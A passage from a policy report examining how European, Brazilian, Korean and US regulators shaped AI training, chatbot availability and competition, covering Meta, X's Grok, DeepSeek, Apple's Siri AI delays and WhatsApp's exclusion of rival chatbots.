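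Meta's legal basis for the training did not change, and it could still use people's data unless they objected. The pause's effect on the training data therefore depends on how many people objected, and the DPC's statement does not include that number. The DPC required Meta to report by October 2025 on how well the safeguards were working.

### The Cologne court's refusal

A German consumer group, the Verbraucherzentrale of North Rhine-Westphalia, asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne for an urgent injunction to stop the training. The court refused on 23 May 2025, four days before the training was due to start.

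The court examined the case only provisionally, as is usual in urgent proceedings. It found that Meta had a legitimate interest in training its models and no less intrusive way to do it as effectively, since so much data cannot be fully anonymised. In weighing that interest against users' rights, it considered that Meta would use only public posts, would remove details such as names and email addresses, and had given people ways to object. It also rejected an argument under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest online platforms, which restricts combining a person's data from different services without consent. The court held that putting Facebook and Instagram posts into one training set did not count as combining data in this sense, because Meta did not link the posts of the same individual.

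The safeguards the DPC had obtained thus helped Meta win. The court also noted that its view matched that of the DPC, which had not moved to stop the training. The result does not show that the DPC was too lenient, because a company should be expected to do better in court after a regulator gets it to comply with the law.

The ruling could not be appealed further in the urgent proceedings, but it did not prevent a full trial. It also ended the last attempt by another authority to intervene before the start date. Fuchs had begun an urgent procedure against Meta in Hamburg under Article 66 of the GDPR, but he dropped it on 27 May, saying that a common European approach was preferable.

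### Brazil's order against the same training

Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, issued a formal order against the same plan. Meta's new policy took effect there on 26 June 2024. On 2 July the ANPD ordered Meta to immediately stop using Brazilians' personal data to train AI, with a fine of 50,000 reais (about $9,000) for each day it failed to comply. The ANPD cited a doubtful legal basis, poor information for users, obstacles to objecting, and risks to children. Later that month Meta also switched off generative AI features it had already released in Brazil, such as a sticker-making tool.

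The ANPD lifted the order on 30 August after it accepted a compliance plan. Meta had to notify users by email and in its apps, offer users and people without accounts a simpler objection form, and exclude the data of anyone under 18 from training until the ANPD finished its investigation. Training could start 30 days after the notices.

| | EU and EEA | United Kingdom | Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|
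| Form of pressure | Request from the DPC | Request from the ICO | Order with daily fines |
| Start of the pause | 14 June 2024 | 14 June 2024 | 2 July 2024 |
| End of the pause | 27 May 2025 | September 2024 | Order lifted 30 August 2024 |
| Main terms | Notices, easier objection form, data filtering | Easier objection form, longer time to object | Notices, easier objection form, no data from minors |
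| Launch of Meta AI | March 2025 | October 2024 | October 2024 |

Brazil's order was the strongest legal tool but produced the shortest pause, at 59 days. The DPC's request, which Meta could have refused, held for more than eleven months. One reason is that the ANPD could lift its order as soon as it was satisfied, whereas the DPC waited for the Board and then consulted authorities in some 30 countries. The terms were similar in all three places and let Meta train on people's posts unless they objected. Brazil's exclusion of minors matched Meta's European plan, which had covered only adults' posts from the start.

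### X and the first use of section 134

X refused a similar request. Verdict reported from the court that X had begun processing Europeans' public posts on 7 May 2024 to train Grok, but had offered an opt-out only from 16 July, and not to everyone at once. The consumer organisations Euroconsumers and Altroconsumo complained to the DPC. According to a legal commentary by Kelly and O'Shea, the organisations argued that X had switched data sharing on by default, explained its purposes badly and collected more data than it needed.

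The DPC asked X to stop the processing, or at least to postpone the next version of Grok. When X declined, the DPC turned to section 134 of Ireland's Data Protection Act 2018, which lets it ask the High Court to suspend, restrict or prohibit the processing of personal data if the DPC sees an urgent need to protect people's rights. Under section 134 the DPC has to persuade a judge in public, with the company's lawyers arguing the other side, whereas in Italy the Garante's president alone had signed the order against ChatGPT. Neither the DPC nor any other lead authority had taken such a step before, according to the DPC's *The DPC welcomes X’s agreement to suspend its processing of personal data* (2024).

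X called the orders the DPC wanted "draconian" and said they would stop it from running essential parts of the platform in Europe. It also argued that it had protected users, with some measures dating from September 2023. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the DPC answered that the measures were insufficient and not fully in place until July. At the hearing on 8 August, Justice Leonie Reynolds accepted that the matter was urgent because X had introduced its safeguards months after it began processing the data.

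X then undertook to suspend its use of the data until the case ended. On 4 September it made the undertaking permanent, and the judge struck out the proceedings with the DPC's consent. The case had lasted less than a month, and the court never decided whether X had broken the law.

X's permanent undertaking was narrower than much of the coverage suggested. It covered data that X was to use for Grok between 7 May and 1 August 2024, which X promised to delete and not process, according to The Irish Times' *High Court dispute between X and data regulator is resolved* (2024). Those dates refer to when X processed the posts, so the data could include posts written years earlier. These terms did not stop X from collecting Europeans' posts again later, although Decision Marketing's *Musk bows to pressure to ditch ‘illegal’ AI training plan* reported that X had agreed to stop training Grok on their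 public posts for good. The DPC had originally asked for much more, including a bar on using X users' personal data to train any AI system the company used.

The case did not delay Grok either. xAI released Grok-2 on 13 August 2024, five days after the hearing. The intervention changed the training data but had no visible effect on who could use the chatbot.

### Whether Grok kept what it had learned

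X's lawyer told the court in September that the company had already deleted the data, but deleting posts does not change a model that has already trained on them. Training adjusts the model's weights slightly with each batch of text, and the influence of any one post is spread across many weights. The reliable remedy is to return to a version of the model from before it trained on the posts and retrain it without them, which is expensive. Cheaper techniques, known as machine unlearning, are meant to suppress particular material in a finished model, but checking that they have worked is difficult.

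X did not publicly promise to retrain or delete any version of Grok. The undertaking, as The Irish Times describes it, covers the data and not the model, and the DPC's announcements in August and September 2024 do not mention retraining or deletion. There is therefore no evidence that anyone removed what Grok had learned from the posts.

It is less clear how much Grok had already learned from the posts. At the August hearing, Justice Reynolds said she understood that X was already using the data for training, and thought the model was the first Grok, but she was visibly unsure of the details. X and the DPC also disputed what counts as processing, which the DPC insisted covers far more than storing data. Deleting the posts would have been a complete remedy if X had only gathered and prepared them by August, but if X had already trained a model on them, the undertaking came too late for that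 model. A trial might have established whether it had, but the settlement left the question open.

The Board's opinion came three months after the settlement, so in August the DPC could not cite the Board's view that an authority may order a company to delete an unlawfully trained model.

### The open inquiry into Grok's training

On 11 April 2025 the Data Protection Commission (2025) opened a formal inquiry into X's use of Europeans' public posts to train the Grok models. It is examining whether the processing was lawful and transparent, the two questions the High Court never ruled on. The inquiry suggests that the undertaking had not settled the matter.

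The DPC issued no decision on Grok in 2025 and appears to have issued none by early December 2026. If the inquiry is still open, it has run for about 20 months, longer than the 15-month limit in the EU's coming procedural rules. xAI has released several new generations of Grok since the summer of 2024. In February 2026 the DPC opened a second inquiry, into sexualised images made with Grok.

The DPC returned to informal requests in November 2026, when it asked X to stop training on information about other people that Grok Bot, X's AI agent, had gathered. X confirmed that it had suspended the practice, according to EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* (2026), which relays a report by POLITICO. The DPC did not need to go to court, as it had in 2024. X may have concluded from the earlier case that refusing would lead to court, although a single case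 is weak evidence for that.

### Delay or lasting protection

noyb's criticism is that the DPC avoids the central legal question. When X settled, the group said the regulator had not pursued the core violations, and it took its own complaints to nine other authorities. Its argument fits the Meta case too. Meta lost eleven months and then did what it had planned to do, on the same legal basis, with better notices and a better form. Google lost four weeks. On this view the companies paid with time, and none of them had to accept a rule that would bind it the next time.

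The Data Protection Commission (DPC) says its supervision achieves most when it happens early. In *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), it calls this supervision a "quasi-regulatory sandbox", in which companies voluntarily show it their products and it can influence the design before they process anyone's data. Linkomies's *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report* says that the DPC dealt with companies over about 180 AI products and services between 2021 and 2025. That is far more than any authority could have investigated formally. But the figure doesn't show how many of those products changed as a result, and most of the evidence about the results comes from the DPC itself.

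The critics are right that the DPC set no lasting limit on training with public posts. Their argument is weaker for users who objected to Meta's plan, because the DPC's intervention gave them an extra year and a working objection form. Italy's more confrontational approach did no better on this point. The Garante also accepted legitimate interest and a right to object, and a court later overturned its fine.

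On 4 December 2026 the Data Protection Commission (DPC) announced a firmer limit, after several companies had planned to train their models on private messages that their AI agents could read while working for a user. These include messages from other people, who have probably never heard of the agent. In its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026), the DPC called such training "a serious intrusion into the private space of users and non-users" and said that it breaks the GDPR. It said the companies had committed not to do it.

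This goes further than anything Meta had to accept, because it rules out a whole category of data instead of leaving people to object. It is also harder to check, because the DPC did not name the companies or publish their commitments. X gave its undertaking to a judge in 2024, so breaking it could have put the company in contempt of court, whereas if one of these companies breaks its commitment, the DPC will have to find out and open a case.

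## DeepSeek in South Korea and Italy

The Chinese AI company DeepSeek had no office outside China, unlike the companies that Ireland's regulator supervised. It released its chatbot app worldwide on 15 January 2025, and by the end of the month the app had topped Italy's download charts. In South Korea, the app was unavailable in app stores for 72 days and returned with changes the privacy regulator had sought. Italy's privacy regulator banned DeepSeek from processing Italians' data, but the website was still answering questions from Italy in December.

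### The Korean suspension

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC) began examining DeepSeek soon after the app's launch. It recommended that the company suspend the service while making fixes. DeepSeek agreed and acknowledged that it had paid too little attention to Korean privacy law. The app was removed from Korean app stores at 6 p.m. on Saturday 15 February, according to Fortune (2025).

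The suspension stopped only new downloads of the app. People who already had the app could keep using it, and the website stayed open to everyone, according to Asia Business Daily's *Temporarily Suspended from 6 p.m. on the 15th*. The PIPC advised these users not to enter personal information.

Press accounts disagree about who suspended the downloads. A Reuters report republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre attributes the suspension to the regulator, while *DeepSeek resumes services in South Korea after privacy compliance* (Lee, 2025) calls it "self-imposed". In the terms used for the earlier cases, the company granted an informal request.

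The PIPC published its findings on 24 April:

- DeepSeek had sent users' data to companies in China and the United States without their consent.
- It had sent the full text of users' prompts to Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, a cloud company affiliated with ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.
- It had trained its models on what people typed without giving them a way to refuse.
- Its privacy policy was available only in Chinese and English.

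DeepSeek answered that it had shared the data to improve the interface and security, and that Volcano Engine was legally separate from ByteDance. The PIPC replied that these improvements did not require sending whole prompts. DeepSeek stopped sending them on 10 April, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025). On 17 March, it had added an opt-out from training. It also introduced age checks and a privacy policy in Korean.

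The PIPC also recommended that DeepSeek delete the prompts it had transferred and appoint a representative in South Korea. According to Radio Free Asia's *China's DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025), if the company accepts such a recommendation within ten days, it becomes binding as a formal corrective order, and the company must report on its compliance within 60 days.

The PIPC let DeepSeek decide when to resume downloads, which it did on 28 April. Lee reports that the company had formally accepted the recommendations, although Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* describes the acceptance as partial.

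There is strong evidence that the PIPC caused these changes. DeepSeek made them during the inspection, and they corrected the faults the PIPC had identified. The change in availability was temporary, but the data changes were meant to last. The PIPC planned at least two follow-up inspections, according to MLex's *DeepSeek urged to rectify South Korea privacy lapses over data transfers* (2025). Even so, an inspector in Seoul would struggle to confirm that a cloud company in Beijing had deleted every copy of the prompts.

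### Italy's ban

On 28 January 2025 the Garante, which had suspended ChatGPT in 2023, asked DeepSeek what personal data it collected, from where, for what purpose and on what legal basis, and whether it kept the data in China. It also asked what DeepSeek used to train its models. The company had 20 days to answer, according to the Garante's *The Italian Data Protection Authority requests information from Deepseek* (2025).

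The app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores the next day. The Garante's president, Pasquale Stanzione, told the news agency ANSA (2025) he didn't know if this "was down to us or not". In a reply to the Garante dated the same day, DeepSeek said that it had itself removed the app, had not entered the Italian market, had no plans to do so, and was not subject to the GDPR.

The GDPR applies to a company outside the EU if it evidently intends to offer goods or services to people in the EU. A website they can reach does not by itself show that intent. DeepSeek could argue that it had none, because its privacy policy was only in English and it ran no advertising campaigns in Italy. But it had listed its app in the Italian app stores, which is hard to reconcile with never having entered the market. *DeepSeek One Year Later* (2026), a study of the regulators' responses, also finds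 the company's position unpersuasive.

The Garante rejected the argument on 30 January and immediately prohibited DeepSeek from processing the data of people in Italy. According to the Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), the company had failed to cooperate, inform users properly, identify a legal basis for each use of their data and appoint an EU representative. The Garante also treated the storage of data in China as a breach of the GDPR's security rules.

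In its order, the Garante called the restriction "definitive", although it had acted urgently and had not finished its investigation. The Garante set no conditions for lifting the restriction. In 2023, it had given OpenAI nine such conditions after the company offered to cooperate.

DeepSeek had no EU establishment and therefore no lead authority, so it could not challenge this order on the ground that later defeated the Garante's fine against OpenAI. *DeepSeek One Year Later* lists investigations in 12 other EU countries, including Ireland, France and Germany.

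### Whether Italians could still use DeepSeek

DeepSeek withdrew the app before the ban, a day after receiving the Garante's questions. The questions probably prompted the withdrawal.

On the day of the order, the Garante found that people in Italy could still reach DeepSeek's website and that registered users could log in. DeepSeek was limiting new registrations, but it attributed this to cyberattacks. The order bound only DeepSeek and did not require internet providers to block the site.

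More than ten months later, on 10 December 2025, officials at Italy's competition and consumer authority, the Autorità Garante della Concorrenza e del Mercato (AGCM), asked the chatbot in Italian how it was and got a friendly answer (AGCM, 2025). They also asked it to explain Pythagoras's theorem. The AGCM's decision describes the web version as accessible from Italy since November 2023 and does not mention the Garante's ban.

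The Garante had warned DeepSeek that ignoring the order could bring criminal penalties and fines. But without help from China, it is difficult to collect a fine from a company with no office or staff in Europe, or to prosecute its managers.

### The consumer settlement in Italy

The AGCM was testing DeepSeek because of a separate consumer-law case. It had objected that DeepSeek did not adequately warn users about hallucinations, the false or invented statements that chatbots sometimes produce. The only warnings were in English and said that answers were "for reference only".

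DeepSeek did not respond when the AGCM tried to notify it in April 2025, so the authority published the notice in its bulletin in June. By September the company had hired lawyers in Milan and was offering commitments. The AGCM made them binding on 16 December and closed the case without finding an infringement. DeepSeek promised to:

- display a permanent warning in Italian below the chat box, and another on the registration page
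- add a warning to answers on sensitive subjects such as medicine, law and finance
- translate its terms of use into Italian and show them to users with Italian internet addresses
- work on reducing hallucinations in its models.

DeepSeek had 90 days to carry out the commitments and 120 days to report back. A breach could bring a fine of up to €10 million, and repeated breaches a business suspension of up to 30 days. By April 2026 the Italian warnings were in place, according to the AGCM's *The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on "hallucination" risks* (2026).

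Only the promise to reduce hallucinations concerned the model itself, and it set no target. DeepSeek's *Formulario impegni* (2025), the text of the commitments, describes much of the technical work as already done, including building special question-and-answer pairs for training and connecting the model to live web search. So it would be hard to show that the AGCM caused any later improvement in accuracy.

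The settlement left Italy's position inconsistent. One authority had forbidden DeepSeek to process Italians' data, while another had negotiated the wording of warnings shown to Italian users. According to the AGCM, the Italian terms of use would be the first version of the site adapted to any country, although DeepSeek had earlier said it had no plans to enter the Italian market.

### Why the two privacy cases ended differently

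*DeepSeek One Year Later* contrasts Italy's ban with South Korea's "sustained engagement". The PIPC got more from DeepSeek than the Garante did, but the company was also more willing to cooperate in South Korea. In March, the PIPC's chair, Ko Hak-su, said that DeepSeek considered the Korean market important and had promised to try to follow Korean law, Asia Business Daily reported. In Italy, the company denied being subject to the law at all.

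The legal problems also differed. DeepSeek could meet most of the Korean objections by changing its notices, offering choices and no longer sending prompts to one contractor. EU law is stricter about transfers abroad, and a better privacy notice would not be enough to comply. A company may send personal data outside the EU only if the data stay protected to a similar standard, and the EU has not recognised China as meeting that standard.

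### Berlin's notice to Apple and Google

Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, relied on the rules for data transfers. On 6 May 2025 Kamp asked DeepSeek to make its data transfers to China lawful, stop them, or withdraw its app from the German app stores, but DeepSeek refused.

On 27 June Kamp reported the DeepSeek app to Apple and Google as illegal content, arguing that Chinese authorities have extensive access to company data and that users have no effective legal remedy in China (Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection, 2025). The EU's Digital Services Act lets anyone notify an online platform of illegal content, and the platform must then review it and decide what to do.

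App stores are an obvious place to enforce the law against a provider with no local office, because Apple and Google have European subsidiaries and can remove an app from one country's store. But a notice that an app is illegal is not an order to remove it. Under the Digital Services Act, a notice makes a platform legally aware of illegal content only if a careful company could recognise the illegality without detailed legal analysis. That test is hard to meet in a dispute about Chinese surveillance law and European rules on data transfers.

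Both companies refused to block the app, according to the commissioner's annual report, *Jahresbericht der Berliner Beauftragten für Datenschutz und Informationsfreiheit zum 31. Dezember 2025*. Kamp planned to complain through the stores' internal procedures and said out-of-court dispute settlement could follow.

The Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* criticises Berlin's approach for asking app stores to judge complex privacy disputes. It also warns that non-binding notices could make an app illegal in one EU country while it stays lawful in another. These objections are reasonable, but Kamp had few better options, because a ban like Italy's would have bound only DeepSeek, which had already refused to comply.

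### Models that anyone can download

Even if Apple and Google had agreed, people could still have used DeepSeek's models, because the company publishes the models' weights for anyone to download. Anyone with a powerful enough computer can run a model without connecting to DeepSeek's servers, and other companies can offer it on their own.

| Way of using DeepSeek | South Korea, February to April 2025 | Italy, from January 2025 | Germany, after Berlin's notice |
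|---|---|---|---|
| Downloading the app | Stopped for 72 days | Stopped when DeepSeek removed the app | Continued |
| Using an app already installed | Continued | Still possible on the day of the ban | Continued |
| Using the website | Continued | Still possible in December 2025 | Outside the notice |
| Running downloaded weights | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected |

The orders did not apply to the model's weights because they regulated how DeepSeek handled people's data. When someone runs the model at home, the prompts stay on that person's computer and DeepSeek processes no data. If another company hosts the model, that company receives the prompts and must comply with privacy law itself. Either arrangement largely resolves a regulator's concerns about data going to China, but would not address concerns about what the model can do, because the user has the same model with or without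 the app.

A regulator could order DeepSeek to take down the files, but this would not affect copies on other people's computers. The Berlin commissioner's annual report notes that once a developer has published a model, removing personal data absorbed in training may require deleting or retraining every copy. Deletion is more practical when one company holds the model. South Korea's PIPC ordered deletion in a case involving the payment company Kakao Pay, according to the IAPP.

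The same limit applies to DeepSeek's promise in Italy to reduce hallucinations. People who download a later, more accurate model would benefit, but copies of the older models would not change.

### The position at the end of 2026

DeepSeek's app is back in South Korean app stores, and Digital Policy Alert's *Personal Information Protection Commission issued investigation finding on DeepSeek* marks the case as concluded in November 2025. Italy's Garante has not announced lifting its ban, and the consumer commitments have no end date. Berlin's planned complaint against Apple and Google has had no public result.

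The US government has since tried to restrict both DeepSeek's app and products built on its models. A Department of Homeland Security order published in October 2026 requires federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek products and stop buying them. The order also covers other companies' products developed with DeepSeek's technology, according to EconoTimes' *DHS Order Extends DeepSeek Restrictions to Third-Party Products* (2026).

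This order can cover downloaded models because it binds the agencies that might use them and does not depend on DeepSeek's cooperation. It applies to 102 agencies but not to private users. Udinmwen (2026), in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*, notes that products containing DeepSeek's technology are hard to track. ChinaTechNews' *Beijing Hits Back After U.S. Orders Federal Agencies to Ban Chinese AI* (2026) reports that there was no public evidence that any agency was using DeepSeek, so the order may have changed little in practice.

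## Competition law: Apple Intelligence and rival chatbots on WhatsApp

Unlike the privacy regulators in the earlier cases, competition authorities are concerned with whether rival companies can reach customers, but their rules have also affected which AI features people can use. Apple has held back AI features from iPhones and iPads in the EU, and blames the Digital Markets Act (DMA). On WhatsApp the effect was the opposite, because competition authorities ordered Meta to let rival chatbots back in after it had shut them out.

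### Equal access to the iPhone

Under ordinary competition law, an authority must show that a company is dominant and has abused its position. The DMA's duties apply in advance, without proof of harm. They bind only companies that the European Commission, the EU's executive, has designated as "gatekeepers", and only for particular services. The Commission's *EU Citizens Q&A* lists Apple's as the App Store, the Safari browser, and iOS and iPadOS, the operating systems of the iPhone and iPad. The Mac's operating system is not covered.

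The most important duty for AI features is in Article 6(7), on interoperability. A gatekeeper must give other companies free and equally effective access to the hardware and software features that its own products use. If Apple's Siri can send a message through another app, a rival assistant must be able to do so too, provided the user agrees. Apple may take measures to protect the integrity of the system, but it must justify them as strictly necessary and proportionate.

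This duty is much broader for an AI assistant than for most features. Apple's AirDrop only shares files, but an assistant may read messages, open files and buy things in any app, so a rival with equal access could do the same.

The Commission can issue a specification decision telling a gatekeeper how to comply, which takes up to six months and carries no fine. If it finds that a gatekeeper has broken the law, it can fine the company up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover, or 20% for repeated breaches. In April 2025 the Commission fined Apple €500 million under another article of the DMA, for restricting how app developers could direct customers to cheaper offers.

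### The first delay, 2024 to 2025

On 21 June 2024 Apple said that it did not expect to bring Apple Intelligence to EU users that year. Apple Intelligence is a set of AI features for tasks such as rewriting text, summarising notifications and making images. Apple also held back iPhone Mirroring, which lets people control an iPhone from a Mac, and improved screen sharing. It cited "regulatory uncertainties" from the Digital Markets Act (DMA) and said that the DMA's interoperability requirements could force it to weaken privacy and security.

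The Commission replied that gatekeepers were welcome to offer their services in Europe if they followed the rules. Margrethe Vestager, then competition commissioner, called Apple's statement a "stunning" admission that the features would disable competition. No authority had asked for a delay.

Apple Intelligence came out in the United States on 28 October 2024. Mac users in the EU could use it from the same day if they set their computers to US English. It reached iPhones and iPads in the EU on 31 March 2025, five months after the American launch.

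The five-month delay affected most Europeans less than it would have if Apple Intelligence had already supported their languages. It worked only in English until the March update, which also added French, German, Italian and Spanish. People who wanted to use it in one of those four languages would have had to wait until then even without the DMA.

Apple did not explain publicly what had removed its uncertainty. The text of the DMA had not changed. The Commission had issued two specification decisions to Apple that March, but one covered connected devices such as headphones and watches, and the other covered how Apple handled developers' requests for access. The most ambitious feature Apple had announced, a version of Siri that could draw on personal information and act inside apps, was not ready anywhere. That version would have raised the hardest questions about equal access, so its absence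 probably made the European launch easier. MacRumors (2026) reports that Apple agreed in May 2026 to pay $250 million to settle a US class action over the Siri delay.

A smaller delay followed in September 2025, when Apple launched live translation through its AirPods earphones, but not in the EU. The feature arrived there in December, and Apple attributed the wait to extra engineering needed to comply with the DMA.

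### Siri AI in 2026

On 8 June 2026, Apple announced the rebuilt assistant, now called Siri AI, and said that it would not come to iPhones or iPads in the EU with that autumn's software. Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) says that EU users will have Siri AI on Macs and the Vision Pro headset, but not on the Apple Watch, because the watch needs a paired iPhone that runs the assistant.

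Apple said the Commission wanted any virtual assistant to have "nearly unlimited access" to a user's device from the day Siri AI launched. Apple argued that attackers can hijack AI systems to steal passwords and photos or to change files and account settings. It had designed an intermediary, the Trusted System Agent, to let rival assistants safely use the same features. Apple planned to launch Siri AI first and phase in the intermediary over 18 months, but the Commission rejected this plan.

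The Commission denies that the DMA stopped the launch. On its Q&A page, it says that the decision to release a product is "Apple's only" and that Apple asked for an exemption of more than 18 months but made no concrete proposal that would comply. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told reporters that such an exemption would deny every other AI agent an equal chance on the iPhone. He compared the Commission to a police officer who cannot excuse a driver from the speed limit, according to AP (2026).

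Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, and the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, discussed the dispute by video on 30 June. *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold ‘constructive’ talks* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported no change in Siri AI's status. Apple released the assistant elsewhere on 14 September and added languages on 26 October. By early December, it had not announced a release date for it on iPhones or iPads in the EU.

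Europeans still lack some other features. PhoneArena's *The Siri AI debacle on your iPhone is Apple's fault* lists control of an iPhone from a Mac and certain Maps features among those whose absence Apple attributes to the DMA. It also lists live translation on AirPods, although that had reached the EU six months earlier. The Apple Intelligence features of 2025 remain available in the EU.

### Legal necessity or bargaining tactic

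Apple and the Commission both say that they held talks, that Apple wanted about 18 months, and that the Commission refused. Apple's "gradual rollout" and the Commission's "exemption" appear to be the same plan, under which Siri AI would have faced little competition on the iPhone while rivals waited for access. The Commission is right that the DMA does not ban Siri AI, but on the Commission's reading, the law does prevent Apple from launching Siri AI first and giving rivals access later.

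Siri AI's availability on the Mac is the best evidence that the DMA affected Apple's decision. In the EU, Apple withholds Siri AI from the iPhone and iPad, whose operating systems the Commission has designated under the DMA, but offers it on the Mac and Vision Pro, whose operating systems have not been designated. The Apple Watch lacks the feature only because the watch depends on the iPhone. Privacy law, a shortage of servers or slow translation would have affected the Mac as well. The same pattern appeared in 2024.

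But that pattern cannot show that Apple had no choice, because a company trying to pressure the Commission would withhold the product from the same devices. Nicolas (2026), in *Siri AI (nicht) in Europa*, finds the delay less remarkable than the unusually sharp press release, and reports that critics see a deliberate strategy to pressure the EU. Apple does want the law changed. In a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, it complains of the Commission's "extreme interpretations" and proposes amending several articles.

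Apple has also opposed the same duty in a case about Google, its main competitor. In January 2026 the Commission opened specification proceedings on how Google must let other companies' AI agents use Android, its phone operating system, on equal terms with its own Gemini. Under the draft measures of April, a rival agent could send an email through the user's preferred app or order food. Apple responded with a paper of nearly 40 pages, in which it accuses the Commission of several legal errors, such as extending access to uses that the gatekeeper doesn't pursue with its own services. So Apple objects to the scope of the rule as well as the timetable.

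Withholding a flagship feature is expensive for Apple, which counts against the bargaining theory. Europe brought in nearly 27% of Apple's sales in the year before the announcement, according to PhoneArena, although Apple's definition of Europe extends well beyond the EU. The security problem is also real, since malicious text in a web page or an email can trick an AI agent into acting against its user. But the DMA allows proportionate safeguards, and Apple's proposal implies that rivals can be given safe access. The two sides mostly disagree about who should wait while Apple builds that access.

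A member of the public asked the Commission for its correspondence with Apple about Siri AI, which might have shown how serious each side's proposals were. The Commission's competition department refused, according to the request published on AsktheEU, *DMA compliance assessment of Apple's "Siri AI"*.

Both Apple delays count as anticipation, the weakest level of causation, because no authority ordered or requested them. The evidence that regulation caused the delay is stronger for 2026 than for 2024. In 2024 Apple cited uncertainty before it had a finished product, and later launched without any public change in the law. In 2026 the Commission confirmed it had rejected a specific plan. The DMA was very probably the reason Siri AI did not reach European iPhones in September. The length of the delay is partly Apple's choice, much as Meta chose to withhold its assistant from Europe when the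 Irish regulator had asked only for a pause in training.

### How Meta closed WhatsApp to other chatbots

Businesses connect their systems to WhatsApp through the WhatsApp for Business API, which an airline can use to send boarding passes. AI companies used it to offer chatbots that people could message like any other contact. These included ChatGPT, Perplexity and smaller assistants such as Luzia and Poke. OpenAI said that more than 50 million people had used ChatGPT this way.

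On 15 October 2025 Meta changed the terms of WhatsApp's business interface to bar companies whose main product was a general-purpose AI assistant. A shop or airline could still use AI to answer its customers. The ban took effect on 15 January 2026 for assistants already on WhatsApp, leaving Meta AI as the only general-purpose chatbot there.

Meta said that the interface was meant for businesses serving customers and that the chatbots strained its systems. Teresa Ribera, who is responsible for EU competition policy, said instead that Meta seemed to expect to use WhatsApp's reach to benefit its own assistant and push out rivals (Ribera, 2026, *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*).

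### Italy's order before the deadline

Italy's competition authority, the AGCM, acted first. It also accepted DeepSeek's promises about warnings, but here it used its competition powers. It had been investigating Meta since July 2025 for building Meta AI into WhatsApp. After Meta changed its terms, the AGCM widened the case and imposed interim measures, as escadas describes in *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures*. The order came in late December, about three weeks before the ban would have applied to existing chatbots.

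Meta told developers that the ban would not apply to users with Italian phone numbers, so chatbots already on WhatsApp could stay available to them. Meta could easily limit the exemption to one country because WhatsApp identifies users by phone number.

From 16 February 2026, Meta reportedly charged AI companies in Italy about six euro cents for each reply their chatbots sent on WhatsApp. The companies had previously paid nothing for most messages, because WhatsApp charges businesses for many of the messages they initiate, such as advertisements, but lets them answer customers free of charge. Chatbots mostly send answers, so the new fee applied to nearly all their messages.

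### The Commission's order

The European Commission opened its own investigation on 4 December 2025, initially covering the European Economic Area outside Italy. It relied on the general EU ban on abusing a dominant position, not the Digital Markets Act, although WhatsApp is a designated service under that act (The Irish Times, 2026). According to GDN Online, the complaints came from the California company behind Poke, the French start-up Agentik and a Spanish rival.

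In February 2026 the Commission told Meta that it might impose interim measures. On 4 March, before the Commission had ordered anything, Meta readmitted rival assistants to WhatsApp for a fee, reportedly about 5 to 13 euro cents a reply depending on the country. At those rates, a conversation with 20 replies would cost the chatbot's developer €1 to €2.60, which is hard to recover from someone using a free assistant. Ribera said the fee was too high for rivals to sustain.

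The order came on 9 June. The European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026) sets out its provisional findings:

- WhatsApp appeared to have been dominant among consumer messaging apps in the European Economic Area since at least January 2023.
- Meta appeared to have abused that position by refusing access to an interface that it had built for others and previously kept open to them.
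- The March fee had, in practice, the same effect as the ban.
- The market for AI assistants was at a stage where new companies could still challenge large ones, so waiting for a final decision risked serious and irreparable damage.

The order gave Meta five working days to restore the terms in force before 15 October 2025, including free access. It lasts until the investigation ends, or until June 2029 at the latest. Disobeying it could cost Meta up to 10% of its annual turnover, plus daily penalties.

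The Commission had used this power only once before under its current rules, against the chip company Broadcom in 2019. The Commission's press release misprints the year as 2009, which is probably why GDN Online calls the Meta order the first in 17 years. The Broadcom case ended in 2020, when the company gave binding commitments.

Meta called the order "regulatory overreach subsidized by the many European companies that pay" (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). It objected that OpenAI and other very large companies could now use a paid product for free. Meta has a point about cost, since a chatbot may send far more free replies than a shop does. But the complainants included small companies, and the order only kept the old terms in place while the Commission investigated, without deciding what a fair price would be.

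In the full decision, published in October, the Commission also rejected Meta's arguments that rivals did not need WhatsApp and that technical pressure justified excluding them, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*.

### Brazil's order and its suspension

Brazil's competition authority, CADE, ordered Meta on 12 January 2026 to suspend the new terms while it investigated. Meta exempted users with Brazilian phone numbers, as it had done in Italy. Later that month a court in the Federal District suspended CADE's measure. Buza and Deeg (2026), in *Global Digital Policy Roundup*, say that the court's decision let Meta go ahead with its plans until a full review of the competition concerns.

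After the suspension, CADE's tribunal voted in March to uphold the measure, and Meta said it would allow rival chatbots on WhatsApp in Brazil too, reportedly for a fee of about six US cents a reply.

| | Italy | Rest of the European Economic Area | Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim order | December 2025 | June 2026 | January 2026 |
| Effect of the ban on existing chatbots | Exempt before it took effect | Excluded from 15 January 2026 | Exempt, until a court suspended the order |
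| Meta's price per reply | About 6 euro cents from February 2026 | About 5 to 13 euro cents from March 2026, free under the June order | About 6 US cents from March 2026 |
| Later outcome | Access continued for a fee | Meta appealed in August 2026 | CADE's tribunal upheld the measure in March 2026 |

The timing of the orders mattered because restoring a company's access to WhatsApp does not bring back users who have moved to another app in the meantime. Italy's order came before the January deadline, so chatbots there did not have to lose their users. In the rest of the area, rivals spent about seven weeks without access, then three more months facing a fee that the Commission considered equivalent to a ban.

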